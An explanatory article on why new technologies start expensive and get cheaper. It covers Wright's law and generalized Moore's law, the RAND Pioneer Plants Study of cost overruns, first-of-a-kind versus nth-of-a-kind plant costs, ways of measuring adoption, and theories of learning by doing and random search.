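# Cost curves for new technologies: why early prototypes are expensive and how adoption speed has changed over time

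## How cost and adoption are measured

New technologies are usually expensive at first, and many get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. Engineers and governments study this pattern for practical reasons. Before signing a contract, an air force wants to know what the thousandth bomber will cost, and a ministry that subsidises an expensive source of energy wants to know how long the subsidy must last. Researchers also study how quickly households, firms and countries adopt new technologies.

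Research on costs relies on unit cost, which is the inflation-adjusted cost of making one unit, and cumulative production, which is the total number of units made so far.

### Wright's law

The cost curve goes back to *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), an article by Theodore Paul Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation. He plotted the cost of an airplane against its place in the production sequence. Mishina notes in *Learning by New Experiences* that Wright had little data even after years of collecting it, with one series ending before the 150th airplane and the other before the 40th. The curve dropped steeply and then flattened on ordinary graph paper, but it was close to a straight line on logarithmic paper, where equal distances represent equal multiples.

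A straight line on logarithmic paper is a power law, and Wright's law is the claim that unit cost follows one:

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, C(x) is the cost of the x-th unit, C₁ is the cost of the first, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling x multiplies cost by 2^(−b), wherever on the curve the doubling happens. The learning rate is the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling:

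learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

At a learning rate of 20%, the exponent b is about 0.32. In *Profit from the learning curve*, Hirschmann (1964) explained the pattern to managers: the eighth plane takes 80% as much labor as the fourth, and the hundredth takes 80% as much as the fiftieth.

Suppose a product has to become ten times cheaper before most people can afford it. Each doubling multiplies the cost by 0.8, so the number of doublings d has to satisfy 0.8^d = 0.1, which gives d ≈ 10.3. Ten and a bit doublings sounds modest, but 2^10.3 is roughly 1,280. If the industry has made 1,000 units so far, it will reach the target at about 1.28 million. The answer is also very sensitive to the learning rate:

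| Learning rate | Exponent b | Doublings for a tenfold fall | Growth in cumulative production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | 21.9 | about 3.8 million times |
| 20% | 0.32 | 10.3 | about 1,280 times |
| 30% | 0.51 | 6.5 | about 88 times |

*Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey that found most learning rates in the literature lie between 5% and 40%. The paper adds that minerals and fossil fuels mostly have an exponent near zero, which means their costs show no lasting decline. A forecaster who doesn't know whether a new product will have a learning rate of 10% or 30% therefore can't tell whether a tenfold fall in cost needs a several-millionfold expansion in cumulative production or a hundredfold one.

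Since only ratios matter, the same extra output lowers the cost of a young technology far more than that of an old one. At the 20% rate, making a thousand more units cuts a product's cost by more than half if only 100 already exist, but by about 0.3% if 100,000 do. *FTT:Power* (2012), a model of the world's electricity sector, includes this effect in its treatment of competing power sources.

The formula has been ambiguous from the start about which cost it describes. Wright's rule concerned the average labour cost of all planes built so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967). J. R. Crawford, working from aircraft data of the Second World War, applied the rule to the labour hours of each individual plane. After the first few units, the two versions give nearly parallel lines at different heights. If the average falls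 by 20% per doubling, the latest plane takes about a third fewer hours than the average of all planes so far. Both definitions are still in use. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) defines its cost variable as an average, so readers need to convert its numbers before comparing them with a curve for individual units.

Engineers and consultants have called the relationship a learning curve, a progress curve and an experience curve, and the word "learning" suggests a cause. Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright took care not to call his result a learning curve. Two of the three explanations Wright proposed also fit ordinary economies of scale, the savings from making more per year or from larger plants. The term "learning rate" is still used for how fast cost falls as production accumulates, whatever the cause.

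### Generalized Moore's law

The main rival to Wright's law has time on the horizontal axis instead of production. Moore's law, in its original form, concerned the number of transistors on a chip, which grew exponentially year after year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, work with a generalized version, in which the cost of any technology falls exponentially at a rate particular to that technology:

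C(t) = C₀ · e^(−mt)

C₀ is the cost at the starting date, t is the number of years since then, and m is the rate of decline. When m is small, it is close to the fraction by which the cost falls each year, so m = 0.05 means a fall of about 5% a year. A tenfold fall takes 2.3/m years.

Costs fall at very different rates for different products. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, fitted both laws to 51 products. They estimated an m of 0.121 for solar panels, a fall of about 11% a year, which would cut costs tenfold in 19 years. For transistors, m is 0.498, and a tenfold fall takes less than five years. For primary aluminium, m is 0.022, and the same fall would take about a century.

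In practice the two laws are hard to tell apart, because they predict the same costs whenever cumulative production grows by a steady percentage each year. But their implications for policy are very different. If every solar factory in the world had closed for ten years, the cost of a panel would have fallen by 70% under the generalized Moore's law, with the rate above, but would not have changed under Wright's law. A government that pays for early production to make later production cheaper is assuming that something like Wright's law holds.

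### Price, quality and the starting point

Both formulas require a series of costs, and Wright's law also requires a count of units. Good data on either are rare, so researchers make three substitutions that can change the slope.

The most common way to measure a technology's cost is to use its price. Firms seldom publish what a product costs them to make, whereas prices are easy to find. The solar figures that Lafond and colleagues use, for example, are average selling prices, corrected for general inflation. This method works as long as price and cost change by the same percentage, but often they don't. A company that expects its costs to drop may sell its first units at a loss to win customers, then hold the price steady as the cost falls below it. The price data would then be flat during the years when production improved fastest. Later, competitors may enter the market and reduce profit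 margins, so the price may fall sharply even though production costs haven't changed.

Different measures of cost can fall by very different amounts, as they did for the B-17 bomber. Mishina studied the Boeing plant in Seattle that built almost all of Boeing's B-17s. The first five planes of the mass-produced version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each, not counting engines and armament. By August 1944 this had fallen 89%, to 15,316 hours. The price the government paid Boeing fell only 40%, from $242,200 for the first of these planes to $144,824 for the last. Neither measure is the unit cost, because labour hours leave out materials, which make up most of the cost of a complete aircraft, and the price was what the government and Boeing had agreed on.

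The B-17 also changed while Boeing was building it. The basic design stayed fixed after 1941, but later planes carried more armament, so the government was paying less for a better machine. Cost per airplane doesn't reflect that improvement. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) has the same problem with transistors. One inside a modern chip performs quite differently from the separate component of earlier decades, yet each counts as one unit. When quality rises and the unit stays the same, the curve understates progress. It can also overstate progress if a manufacturer lowers its cost by leaving things out.

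Some early students of aircraft production tried to find a better unit by dividing labour hours by weight, but as Colasuonno recounts, this introduced its own distortions. Heavy airframes needed fewer hours per pound than light ones, and combat planes needed more than trainers. For energy technologies, *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (Ouassou, Straus and colleagues, 2021) lists three measures of cost, which are cost per kilowatt of capacity, per unit and per amount of energy delivered. For the other axis of the cost curve, it lists installed capacity, number of installations and total energy produced. A wind turbine that costs the same per kilowatt as its predecessor but generates more electricity over its life shows clear progress only when cost is measured per amount of energy delivered.

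Forecasters also have to decide what counts as the same technology. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) examines electrolyzers, machines that split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The two main commercial types differ in their materials, production methods and supply chains. If a forecaster puts both on one curve and only the first type is then built, the forecast shows the second getting cheaper too. Separate curves avoid this problem but assume that building one type never makes the other cheaper. Atouife and Jenkins think such spillovers exist but are unlikely to be complete, and they recommend running forecasts under several curve structures. That seems right, since there is rarely enough data on a young technology to pick one.

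The third source of error is where the count begins. Wright's law requires cumulative production from the first unit, but most data sets start later. Suppose an industry's cumulative production doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 units while its unit cost falls by 20%, which is a learning rate of 20%. If the records omit the first 900 units, production appears to rise from 100 to 1,100, or about three and a half doublings, and the same fall in cost gives a learning rate of 6%.

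Lafond and colleagues estimate the production that came before the records by assuming that output had always grown at the rate seen in the data. They divide the first recorded year's output by the yearly growth rate, so an industry that made 100 units in that year and grew by 10% a year is assumed to have made 1,000 units before it. The correction is small for fast-growing products but can outweigh the recorded data for slow-growing ones. Milk output grew by less than 1% a year, so the method adds more than a hundred years' worth of output at the first recorded year's level, and the fitted exponent comes out at 2.6. That corresponds to a learning rate of 83%, even though milk's performance (the database has no cost series for it) improved by about 2% a year. The researchers say the correction may or may not be meaningful, depending on the product.

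Even with a complete count, the result depends on which part of the curve an analyst fits, because real curves bend. According to Colasuonno, Wright's own curve for total cost changed slope at the 100th, 1,000th and 10,000th airplane. Johnstone (2024) recounts in *Projecting Future Costs with Improvement Curves* that by the late 1940s other analysts were describing an S-shaped line where Wright had drawn a straight one. A technology's cost may even rise before it reaches the market, so a curve that starts from an early prototype's estimated cost can be badly off. *Interim monitoring of cost dynamics for publicly supported energy technologies*, a study of subsidies for solar and wind power, compared projections based on different periods of past data, and the estimated social cost of the subsidies varied by more than a factor of ten.

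### Measuring adoption

The share of households that own a new product typically follows an S-curve: slow growth at first, then fast, then slow again as the market fills. The usual formula is the logistic function:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

A(t) is the share of households that own the product in year t. K is the ceiling, the share that will eventually own it. The midpoint, t₀, is the year when ownership reaches half the ceiling, and the growth parameter, r, sets how steep the curve is.

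Adoption speed is often measured as the time it takes to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. If s is the share of the ceiling reached so far, the formula rearranges to ln(s/(1 − s)) = r(t − t₀). The left side is about −2.2 at 10% and +2.2 at 90%, so the rise takes about 4.4/r years. That is ten years when r = 0.44 and twenty when r = 0.22.

While ownership is still low, the logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from exponential growth. Early sales figures can therefore give a decent estimate of the growth rate, r, but almost no information about the ceiling, K. If two products have identical first-year sales, one may still end up in every home and the other in only one home out of ten.

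Historical comparisons more often use a simpler number, the years a product took to reach 50% of households. The choice of starting date matters as much here as it does for cost. Suppose one hypothetical device was first built in 1950, went on sale in 1965, and was in 1% of households by 1975 and half by 1985. A second was built in 2000, went on sale in 2004, and was in 1% of households by 2006 and half by 2018. The second device spread faster if the count starts at invention (18 years against 35) or first sale (14 against 20), but slower if it starts at 1% ownership (12 against 10).

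| Clock starts at | First device: years to 50% | Second device: years to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | 35 | 18 |
| First sale | 20 | 14 |
| 1% ownership | 10 | 12 |

The newer device spread almost twice as fast as the older one when counted from invention, but more slowly when counted from 1% ownership. The results differ because the newer device spent far less time in the laboratory and in its first tiny market, but its adoption then followed a slightly gentler S-curve. The same dates can therefore be used to argue that adoption is speeding up or that it isn't. Every version of the measure also leaves out products that never reached half of households, which makes the typical new technology look more successful than it was.

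Comparisons between countries also use adoption lag and intensity of use. The adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. Intensity of use is how much a country uses the technology after it arrives, relative to the size of its population or economy. Suppose one country gets its first telephones five years after their invention and another gets them after fifteen. Their adoption lags differ by ten years. If the first country later has 60 telephones for every 100 people and the second has 10, their intensity of use differs sixfold. Earlier arrival in the second country would not by itself have closed that gap in intensity.

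## Why the first units cost so much, from engineering records

Wright's law starts from the cost of the first unit, C₁, but does not explain why that cost is so high. The most detailed explanations come from engineers who estimate the cost of a new industrial plant, build it, and then compare the estimate with the actual cost.

### Sources of high early cost

Part of the answer is the arithmetic of development spending. Suppose a company spends $500 million developing a machine, and each copy then costs $1 million to make. The average cost of n copies, in millions of dollars, is:

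500/n + 1

The average cost is then $51 million per copy for 10 copies and $1.05 million for 10,000. The last copy costs as much to make as the first, so no learning has taken place. An analyst who fitted Wright's law to those two averages would still report a learning rate of about 32%. The analyst could detect the error with more data, because the average falls by 49% when output doubles from 10 copies to 20 but by less than 5% when it doubles from 5,000 to 10,000.

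First units are also expensive because workers make many of the parts by hand or to order. Suppose a machinist charges $500 for a bracket, while a mould costs $100,000 and then produces brackets for $10 each. The mould is cheaper overall only if the firm needs at least 205 brackets. A firm that needs three will use the machinist, so its prototype is expensive even though it chose the cheapest method.

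A low yield, the share of attempts that produce a working unit, raises the cost further. If each attempt costs $100 and one in ten succeeds, a working unit costs $1,000. If nine in ten succeed, it costs $111. Yields can be very low when a product goes through many steps. With twenty steps that each succeed 95% of the time, only 36% of units make it through all of them. Raising the success rate of each step to 99% increases the yield to 82%.

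A chemical plant has a similar problem when it runs below capacity, because the owner has paid for the whole plant however little it produces. In *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) considered a hypothetical $1.6 billion shale-oil plant whose owners want a 15% return. The plant could sell oil for less than $40 a barrel if it ran at 85% of its design capacity, but would need more than $60 at 50%. Even if it recovered from a bad start, running at 30% for three years and 90% for the remaining seventeen, the price would still have to be above $50.

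Engineers also add safety margins when they don't know how a process will behave. *Toward improved cost guidelines for advanced low-carbon technologies* (Rubin, Berghout and colleagues, 2021) lists oversized vessels and spare equipment among the reasons first plants cost more. For example, the first systems for removing sulphur from the exhaust of coal plants often had a spare absorber, the vessel where the removal takes place. Some margins turn out to be unnecessary. In the early 1980s, American designers of nitrogen-oxide controls worried that US coal, which contains much more sulphur than the coal burned in Japan and Germany, would cause technical problems. According to *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2004), their designs were therefore cautious and expensive until experience showed that cheaper ones worked.

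Early units also cost more because suppliers have no reason to make parts and materials in volume before anyone buys them in volume. A new plant may need a chemical that only its developer produces, in small batches, or several small vessels because nobody yet makes the single large one a later plant would use. According to Third Way's *Why FOAK Nuclear Reactors are So Expensive* (FOAK stands for first-of-a-kind), the builders of a new reactor design have to develop supply chains and production experience from scratch. By about the fifth reactor, the main obstacles are finding sites and workers. Investors also charge more for early projects. In past studies, the US National Energy Technology Laboratory (NETL) added 0.7 percentage points to the cost of capital for high-risk projects, while other analysts add several points.

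The last source of extra cost is repair work after the plant opens. Operators test a new plant with air or water, then at its working temperature and pressure, and finally with the real materials. If the design is wrong, they must pay for more construction while the staff wait and orders go unfilled. At the plants Merrow and colleagues studied, start-up took seven months on average, twice the three and a half that owners had planned. Most plants finished within four months, so a few very long start-ups account for much of the delay.

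A plant can finish start-up and still work poorly. Hess (1985), in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, concluded that it typically takes four or five years to fix the basic performance problems of an innovative process plant. For a plant with a useful life of twenty years, that is a fifth to a quarter of the time available to recover its cost.

### The Pioneer Plants Study

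Merrow and colleagues worked at RAND, an American research organisation, which began its Pioneer Plants Study in 1978 for the US Department of Energy. The department wanted to know whether fuels made from coal and shale could replace imported oil, and the estimated cost of plants to make them kept rising. Companies had built too few of these fuel plants for a statistical analysis, so the researchers collected confidential data from 34 companies on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada. Most of the plants used some technology that was new to commercial production, and a few were standard ones for comparison.

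The study measures cost growth as the ratio of estimated to actual construction cost. A ratio of 0.5 means the plant cost twice the estimate. The researchers had 106 usable estimates for 40 of the plants, made at different stages of planning. They adjusted for inflation and for decisions to change a plant's capacity or products. They also excluded the cost of strikes, bad weather and regulations that came into force after the estimate.

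| When the company made the estimate | Range the industry expected (% of final cost) | Actual average (% of final cost) | Number of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| During research and development | 60–140 | 49 | 7 |
| Later, but before a preliminary design | 70–130 | 62 | 18 |
| With a preliminary design | 80–120 | 78 | 30 |
| With detailed engineering under way | 90–110 | 83 | 27 |
| With detailed engineering nearly complete | 95–105 | 93 | 24 |

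The industry expected its estimates to be too high as often as too low. Instead, the average estimate fell 2 to 11 percentage points below the expected range at every stage. Companies often blamed inflation and new regulations, but all outside causes, including these, accounted for only about a quarter of the average shortfall.

Merrow and colleagues then fitted an equation that predicts the ratio from the features of the plant and the estimate:

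ratio = 1.122 − 0.0030·N − 0.021·I − 0.011·S + 0.0011·D − k·P

- N is the percentage of the estimated cost that goes to technology never used commercially before.
- I is the engineers' rating, from 0 to 5, of how much trouble impurities caused during development.
- S is the number of linked process steps.
- D is the percentage of three minor items, such as land and initial supplies, that the estimate includes.
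- P measures how vague the project still is, from 2 (engineering complete and site studied) to 8 (neither begun).
- k is 0.040 if developers have already tested the process at or near commercial scale, and 0.064 if it is still in research and development.

An example plant has six steps, half its cost in new technology, an impurity rating of 3 and one of the three minor items included. For an estimate made during research, with P at 7, the equation gives a ratio of 0.43, so the plant would cost about 2.3 times the estimate. Once the process is proven and the project fully defined, the ratio rises to 0.80. A standard plant with six steps, no new technology and no impurity trouble would have a ratio of 1.01, almost exactly on budget. Better information closes most of the gap for the example plant, but the new technology and its impurities still leave the final estimate a fifth below the actual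 cost.

The study also measured performance, defined as average output in months 7 to 12 after start-up as a percentage of design capacity. Planners usually assume 85% to 95%. The 43 plants with data averaged 72%, and 22 of them fell short of 85%. Almost a quarter produced less than half their design capacity, and most owners of those plants reported losing money on them.

Four factors explained most of the differences in performance:

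| Factor | Effect on output (percentage points of design capacity) |
|---|---|
| Each process step new to commercial use | −9.7 |
| Each extra 10% of the heat and mass balances known from earlier plants | +3.3 |
| Each point of difficulty with waste handling, on a scale from 0 to 5 | −4.1 |
| The plant processes mainly solids | −17.9 |

The heat and mass balances are equations for how much energy and material flows through each part of the plant, and engineers use them to size the equipment. If they have to calculate the flows from theory and get one wrong, everything downstream may be the wrong size. The number of new steps predicted performance much better than their share of the cost did. This makes sense for a plant whose steps run in one continuous chain, because a cheap step can halt production as completely as an expensive one. The nine plants without new steps averaged 94% of capacity,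 against 66% for the rest.

The cost equation accounts for 83% of the variation in the ratio, and the performance equation accounts for 90% of the variation in output. Those figures probably overstate the method's accuracy. The researchers had more than 400 items of data on each plant, tried many combinations, and measured the fit on the same plants they had used to choose the variables. Company engineers also rated the difficulties after the plants had been built, when they already knew which plants had gone badly. The direction of each effect is more reliable than its exact size, and Merrow and colleagues advised companies to refit the equations to their own projects.

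### Why early estimates are too low

An estimator can't price a component that nobody has designed yet. As engineers work out the details, they may find that the process needs an extra unit to remove impurities, a more expensive alloy to resist corrosion, or more storage to keep production going during breakdowns. These discoveries almost always add to the cost, so the errors in early estimates don't cancel out.

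Early estimates also tend to assume an ideal location. Merrow and colleagues call this the "Anytown, U.S.A. syndrome." A real site has its own soil, roads and local rules, and routinely costs more than the imaginary one.

Developers who hope to sell a process also have a reason to make it look cheap, and plant owners told the researchers that they distrusted developers' estimates. In several cases, managers rejected an estimate as too high, and the estimators cut the allowance for unforeseen costs and made more optimistic assumptions. The new estimate was usually even further from the final cost. The researchers left these cases out of their analysis, so the averages in the table probably understate how far off the industry's working estimates were.

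The same causes appear well beyond the chemical industry. *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies* (Merrow, Chapel and Worthing, 1979) covered weapons programmes, public works and energy plants. In all of them, the main factors included how well planners had defined the system when they estimated its cost, how much it changed afterwards, and how new the technology was.

The Pioneer Plants Study found no improvement in companies' estimates over about twelve years. Most of what a company builds is fairly standard, so its estimates look acceptable on average. Many firms kept no usable records of past estimates, and managers tended to treat each failure as a freak event.

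Estimators add an allowance, called a process contingency, for the unknown costs of a new process. Rubin and colleagues' 2021 paper reproduces the percentages that two American energy research bodies recommend: 40% or more for a new concept with little data, 20–35% after a small pilot plant, and at most 10% for a process already in commercial use. These percentages apply only to the new process, and estimators add a separate allowance for incomplete work on the site. Even so, the process contingencies look small next to the RAND results, where a typical estimate made during research would have had to double.

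This bias distorts comparisons between technologies, because a technology tends to look cheaper the less engineers know about it. Suppose a well-known process will cost $100 million and an experimental one is estimated at $70 million. If the experimental estimate covers only half of the final cost, as the average research-stage estimate did, the experimental plant will cost $140 million.

### Cost increases after the first plant

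Costs can keep rising even after a company has built the first plant and knows what it cost. The best-documented cases are two pollution controls for coal-fired power plants. Flue gas desulphurisation, or scrubbing, removes sulphur dioxide, usually by passing the exhaust through a slurry of limestone. Selective catalytic reduction uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

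The cost of either system depends heavily on the plant and the coal, so comparing past projects without adjustment would be misleading. In their 2004 paper, Rubin and colleagues used cost studies from different years and adjusted them to the same job, such as removing 90% of the sulphur dioxide at a 500-megawatt plant burning coal with 3.5% sulphur. They then plotted the adjusted costs against the total capacity installed worldwide. Each time capacity doubled, construction cost fell by 11% for the sulphur controls and 12% for the nitrogen-oxide controls.

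Those learning rates describe the decline, but costs went up first. In *Use of experience curves to estimate the future cost of power plants*, Rubin, Yeh and colleagues (2007) extended the work to seven technologies and found an early increase in four: the two pollution controls, gas-fired combined-cycle plants and plants that liquefy natural gas. They had no early data for the other three, so costs rose before they fell in every technology they could check. Costs rose mainly because early designs performed badly and broke down. They also note that published learning rates often leave these increases out.

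The omission greatly affects forecasts. Suppose the first working plants cost twice the original estimate, and cost then falls by 12% with each doubling of capacity. Capacity must double 5.4 times, a 43-fold expansion, before cost falls to the original estimate. A forecaster who applied the same learning rate to the original estimate would expect cost to be half that estimate by then.

The second plant can cost more than the first because its designers include from the start what the first plant turned out to lack. The extra spending may still be worthwhile for the owner. Suppose the first plant cost $1 billion and runs at 50% of capacity, while an improved second plant of the same size costs $1.2 billion and runs at 85%. Construction cost is 20% higher per unit of capacity but 29% lower per unit of actual output. Merrow and colleagues expected that the product would commonly get cheaper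 even where the plants did not. For the pollution controls, however, estimated operating costs also rose in the early years.

Learning rates for operating costs can also depend heavily on the early data. For nitrogen-oxide controls, the 2004 paper gave a rate of 28% for operating and maintenance costs but called it an upper bound, because the oldest estimates assumed that the catalyst would last only as long as its manufacturer guaranteed, typically one year. Almost nobody had run the equipment for long, and such pessimistic assumptions accounted for part of the apparent decline in costs. The 2007 paper put the rate at 13%.

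A later plant benefits from the first only if its designers know how the first turned out. Merrow and colleagues warned that a company or government that rushes to start the next plants before the first is running probably gives up much of what it could have learned. They also advised against adding unnecessary improvements to the second plant, because each one brings new uncertainty.

### First-of-a-kind and nth-of-a-kind cost

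Energy analysts quote two costs for a new type of plant. The first-of-a-kind cost is what the first commercial plant of a design costs. The nth-of-a-kind cost is what a plant costs once companies have built several and further experience makes little difference to the cost. NETL's *Technology Learning Curve (FOAK to NOAK)* (2012), a set of guidelines for estimating these costs, notes that analysts often take the fifth plant as the nth, though the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

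The plant count usually applies to one supplier's design, because rivals seldom share enough experience to help each other. It can also restart, because NETL's guidelines treat a plant with a large, untested component as first-of-a-kind even if the company has built many similar ones. Where costs rise over the first few plants, the guidelines suggest starting the curve at the most expensive one, but nobody can tell in advance which plant that will be.

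NETL's suggested learning rates are low, and they shrink as a technology matures: 6% for an experimental technology, 3% from the fifth plant to the eighth, and 1% from the seventeenth on. Under Wright's law, progress per plant already slows as more plants are built, and a falling learning rate slows it further. Rubin and colleagues give some support for a falling rate in their 2004 paper, where they say that technologies typically level off after 30 to 40 years.

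The guidelines apply a separate learning rate to each part of a plant, since even a first-of-a-kind plant consists mostly of familiar equipment. In one worked example, the cost of a plant that turns coal into gas and captures the carbon dioxide starts at $2,817 per kilowatt. With a learning rate of 6% for the gasifier and 1% for the coal-handling equipment, the cost of the whole plant falls about 10% by the fifth plant, to $2,547. Rubin and colleagues (2021) associate rates of 20% to 30% with small, mass-produced modular products such as solar panels, and much lower rates with large plants that workers assemble on site.

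The guidelines note that the starting figure in that example is a conceptual estimate, and analysts should use the cost of an actual first plant instead. In a presentation for the United States Energy Association (USEA, 2023), speakers similarly warned that the first plants with immature technology, such as carbon capture, might cost more than the figures in a more recent cost study. If an estimate already assumes a smoothly running plant, an analyst who subtracts a discount for learning risks counting the same improvement twice.

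Rubin and colleagues (2021) propose a way around this. The analyst first estimates what a commercial plant would cost today, with its spare equipment, expensive finance and frequent stoppages, then applies a learning curve to each part. They also add an allowance for the difficulty of getting new combinations of equipment to work together. The allowance is up to 20% of the cost of the newly combined parts for the first plant, up to 10% for the second and third, up to 5% for the fourth and fifth, and zero after that.

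Cautious analysts can also assume in their forecasts that learning starts later. In their 2007 paper, Rubin and colleagues assumed that the cost of power plants with carbon capture would fall back to current estimates only after companies had built 3 to 10 gigawatts, depending on the type of plant, which is 6 to 20 plants of 500 megawatts each. The researchers based these figures on their own judgement and say that no reliable method exists for predicting the size of an early cost increase.

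### Prototypes that leave no curve

Cost curves leave out failed prototypes, so they can't show that prototypes are always expensive and then get cheap. A curve needs a series of units, and a failed prototype provides one point at most. Suppose engineers build 100 equally expensive prototypes of different technologies. Twenty get cheaper and find buyers, while companies abandon the other eighty. A historian who later collects cost data will find twenty falling curves, even though four out of five prototypes never became cheap.

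The real records show signs of this survivorship bias. Before collecting data on the 44 plants, the RAND researchers had looked at ten projects for new kinds of energy plant. Cost estimates rose sharply for all ten. Companies built only four of the plants, and three of those performed poorly. The sample of 44 includes only completed plants, so it leaves out cancelled projects, which presumably had worse prospects.

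Technologies that survive don't always get cheaper either. Rubin and colleagues' 2021 paper lists studies with negative learning rates, where cost rose as capacity grew, for onshore wind, gas-fired plants and, most severely, nuclear power. Costs also don't fall by themselves. *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, a study of 221 specialty chemicals from one large producer, found the strongest link between cost and accumulated production in products targeted by specific efforts, particularly research on the production process.

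Whether a prototype is expensive also depends on what it is compared with. Merrow and colleagues point out that a first plant can go far over budget and still make its product more cheaply than the technology it replaces. The first unit of a surviving technology will usually look expensive compared with later units, partly because products that never got cheaper were less likely to survive. Past cost curves can therefore help to estimate how fast a new product will get cheaper if people keep buying it, but they give almost no indication of how likely people are to keep buying it.

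## Models of why cost falls as production grows

Wright's law describes how quickly cost falls, but not why. Economists and engineers have proposed several explanations, most of which produce much the same curve. Under some, extra production lowers cost, while under others only research or progress in other industries does.

### Arrow's model

The economist Kenneth Arrow published the best-known explanation in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). He was dissatisfied with forecasts in which technology improves simply because time passes. He wrote that projecting a trend is "basically a confession of ignorance" and gives a government nothing to act on.

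Geanakoplos recounts in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that Arrow surveyed theories of learning and concluded that people learn by solving new problems rather than by repeating old ones. This fits his measure of experience, cumulative gross investment, which counts all past spending on new equipment, including equipment that firms have since scrapped.

Solow (1967), in *Some Recent Developments in the Theory of Production*, explains how the model works. Each new machine has a serial number, G, which equals cumulative investment at the time it was built. In the simplest case it has the same capacity as older machines but needs fewer workers:

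workers per machine = b · G^(−h)

Here b is a constant and h sets the speed of learning. Wright's aircraft data suggested that h is about one third. At that value, each doubling of cumulative investment saves about 21% of the labour, and an eightfold increase saves half.

Nobody in the model pays for this learning, because it is a by-product of investment. Solow's example is the *Titanic*, which still contributes to shipping productivity because building it raised the serial number of every later ship. Its owners could not charge for that contribution. An investor's return is therefore lower than the return to society, and firms left to themselves will tend to invest too little. The same reasoning supports subsidies for early production.

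One of Arrow's own examples fits his model badly. Groth (2016), in *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing*, quotes Arrow's account of the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, which went 15 years without new investment while output per hour of labour rose by almost 2% a year, or about a third in total. Arrow attributed the gain to experience, but in his model the labour a machine needs is fixed when it is built, so Horndal's old equipment should not have become more productive. Solow suggested that employment might generate improvements as much as investment does.

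### Random search

John Muth's 1986 article *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* criticised earlier theories for either failing to match the data or assuming what they were meant to explain. Arrow's formula is open to the second criticism because it assumes the power law. Muth derived the power law from the simpler idea that producers try methods at random and keep the cheaper ones.

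*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) gives a short version of the argument. A producer starts with a cost of 1 and tries one new method after another. Each method's cost is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.

1. If the current cost is c, the chance that the next method is cheaper is also c. At a cost of 0.5, half of all attempts succeed. At 0.01, one in a hundred does.
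2. A successful method can cost anything between 0 and c, so on average it halves the cost.
3. After the cost has halved, the next success takes twice as many attempts on average.
4. Each halving of cost therefore requires roughly a doubling of all the attempts made so far, which is a power law.

The exact result is just as simple. After t attempts, the t random numbers divide the range from 0 to 1 into t + 1 gaps, which are equally long on average. The cheapest method lies at the end of the first gap, so the expected cost is:

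c(t) = 1/(1 + t)

The expected cost is 0.1 after 9 attempts and 0.01 after 99. Improvements become rarer because the chance that attempt t beats all the earlier ones is 1/t. The first thousand attempts produce about seven improvements on average, and the second thousand produce less than one.

This version has a long-run learning rate of 50%, which is much too fast for most products. McNerney and colleagues slow it down by making cheap methods harder to find. They assume the chance that a random method costs less than c is proportional to c^γ, where γ (gamma) measures this difficulty. Cost then falls as t^(−1/γ). At γ = 3, a producer needs eight times as many attempts to halve the cost, and the learning rate is 21%, close to Wright's figure.

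Muth's theory also explains some of the ways real curves depart from a straight line. Cost falls slowly at first. In the formula above, a second attempt cuts the expected cost by only a third. Improvements come at irregular intervals. Muth assumed a fixed set of possible methods, so improvements stop once a producer finds the best one.

Random search leads to Wright's law only if the number of attempts is proportional to the number of units made. That is plausible if workers try changes during production, but the same mathematics applies to a laboratory that makes nothing for sale. In *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976), applied researchers search a given range of possibilities, and basic research shifts the range. If both kinds of research continue at a constant level, technology in the long run improves only as fast as basic knowledge does. More applied research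 narrows the gap between technology and basic knowledge but doesn't raise the long-run rate of improvement.

### Design complexity

In Muth's model, the producer changes one thing at a time, but changing one part of a real machine often requires changes to others. A lighter engine, for example, may need a different mounting. McNerney and colleagues simplified an earlier simulation by Auerswald and others enough to calculate how these dependencies between parts affect the learning rate.

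In their model, a technology consists of n parts, and its cost is the sum of theirs. At each attempt, engineers pick a part at random and redesign it. The change gives new random costs to d parts, namely the chosen part and the d − 1 others that depend on it. The engineers keep the change only if those d parts together cost less than before. In the long run, cost follows a power law in the number of attempts:

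learning rate = 1 − 2^(−1/(γd))

The effect of d is large. Suppose each part of a machine costs a tenth of its maximum and γ is 1. A change to one part succeeds if its new cost, drawn at random, falls below 0.1, a 10% chance. If the change affects two parts, their new costs must total less than 0.2, and the chance of that is only 2%. The table gives the results for up to four parts.

| Parts affected by each change (d) | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Growth in total attempts needed to halve cost | Learning rate |
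|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2 times | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 4 times | 29% |
| 3 | 0.45% | 8 times | 21% |
| 4 | 0.11% | 16 times | 16% |

A tenfold fall in cost takes ten times as many attempts if the parts are independent and 10,000 times as many if each change affects four parts. The total number of parts does not affect the long-run learning rate; more parts only lengthen the slow start.

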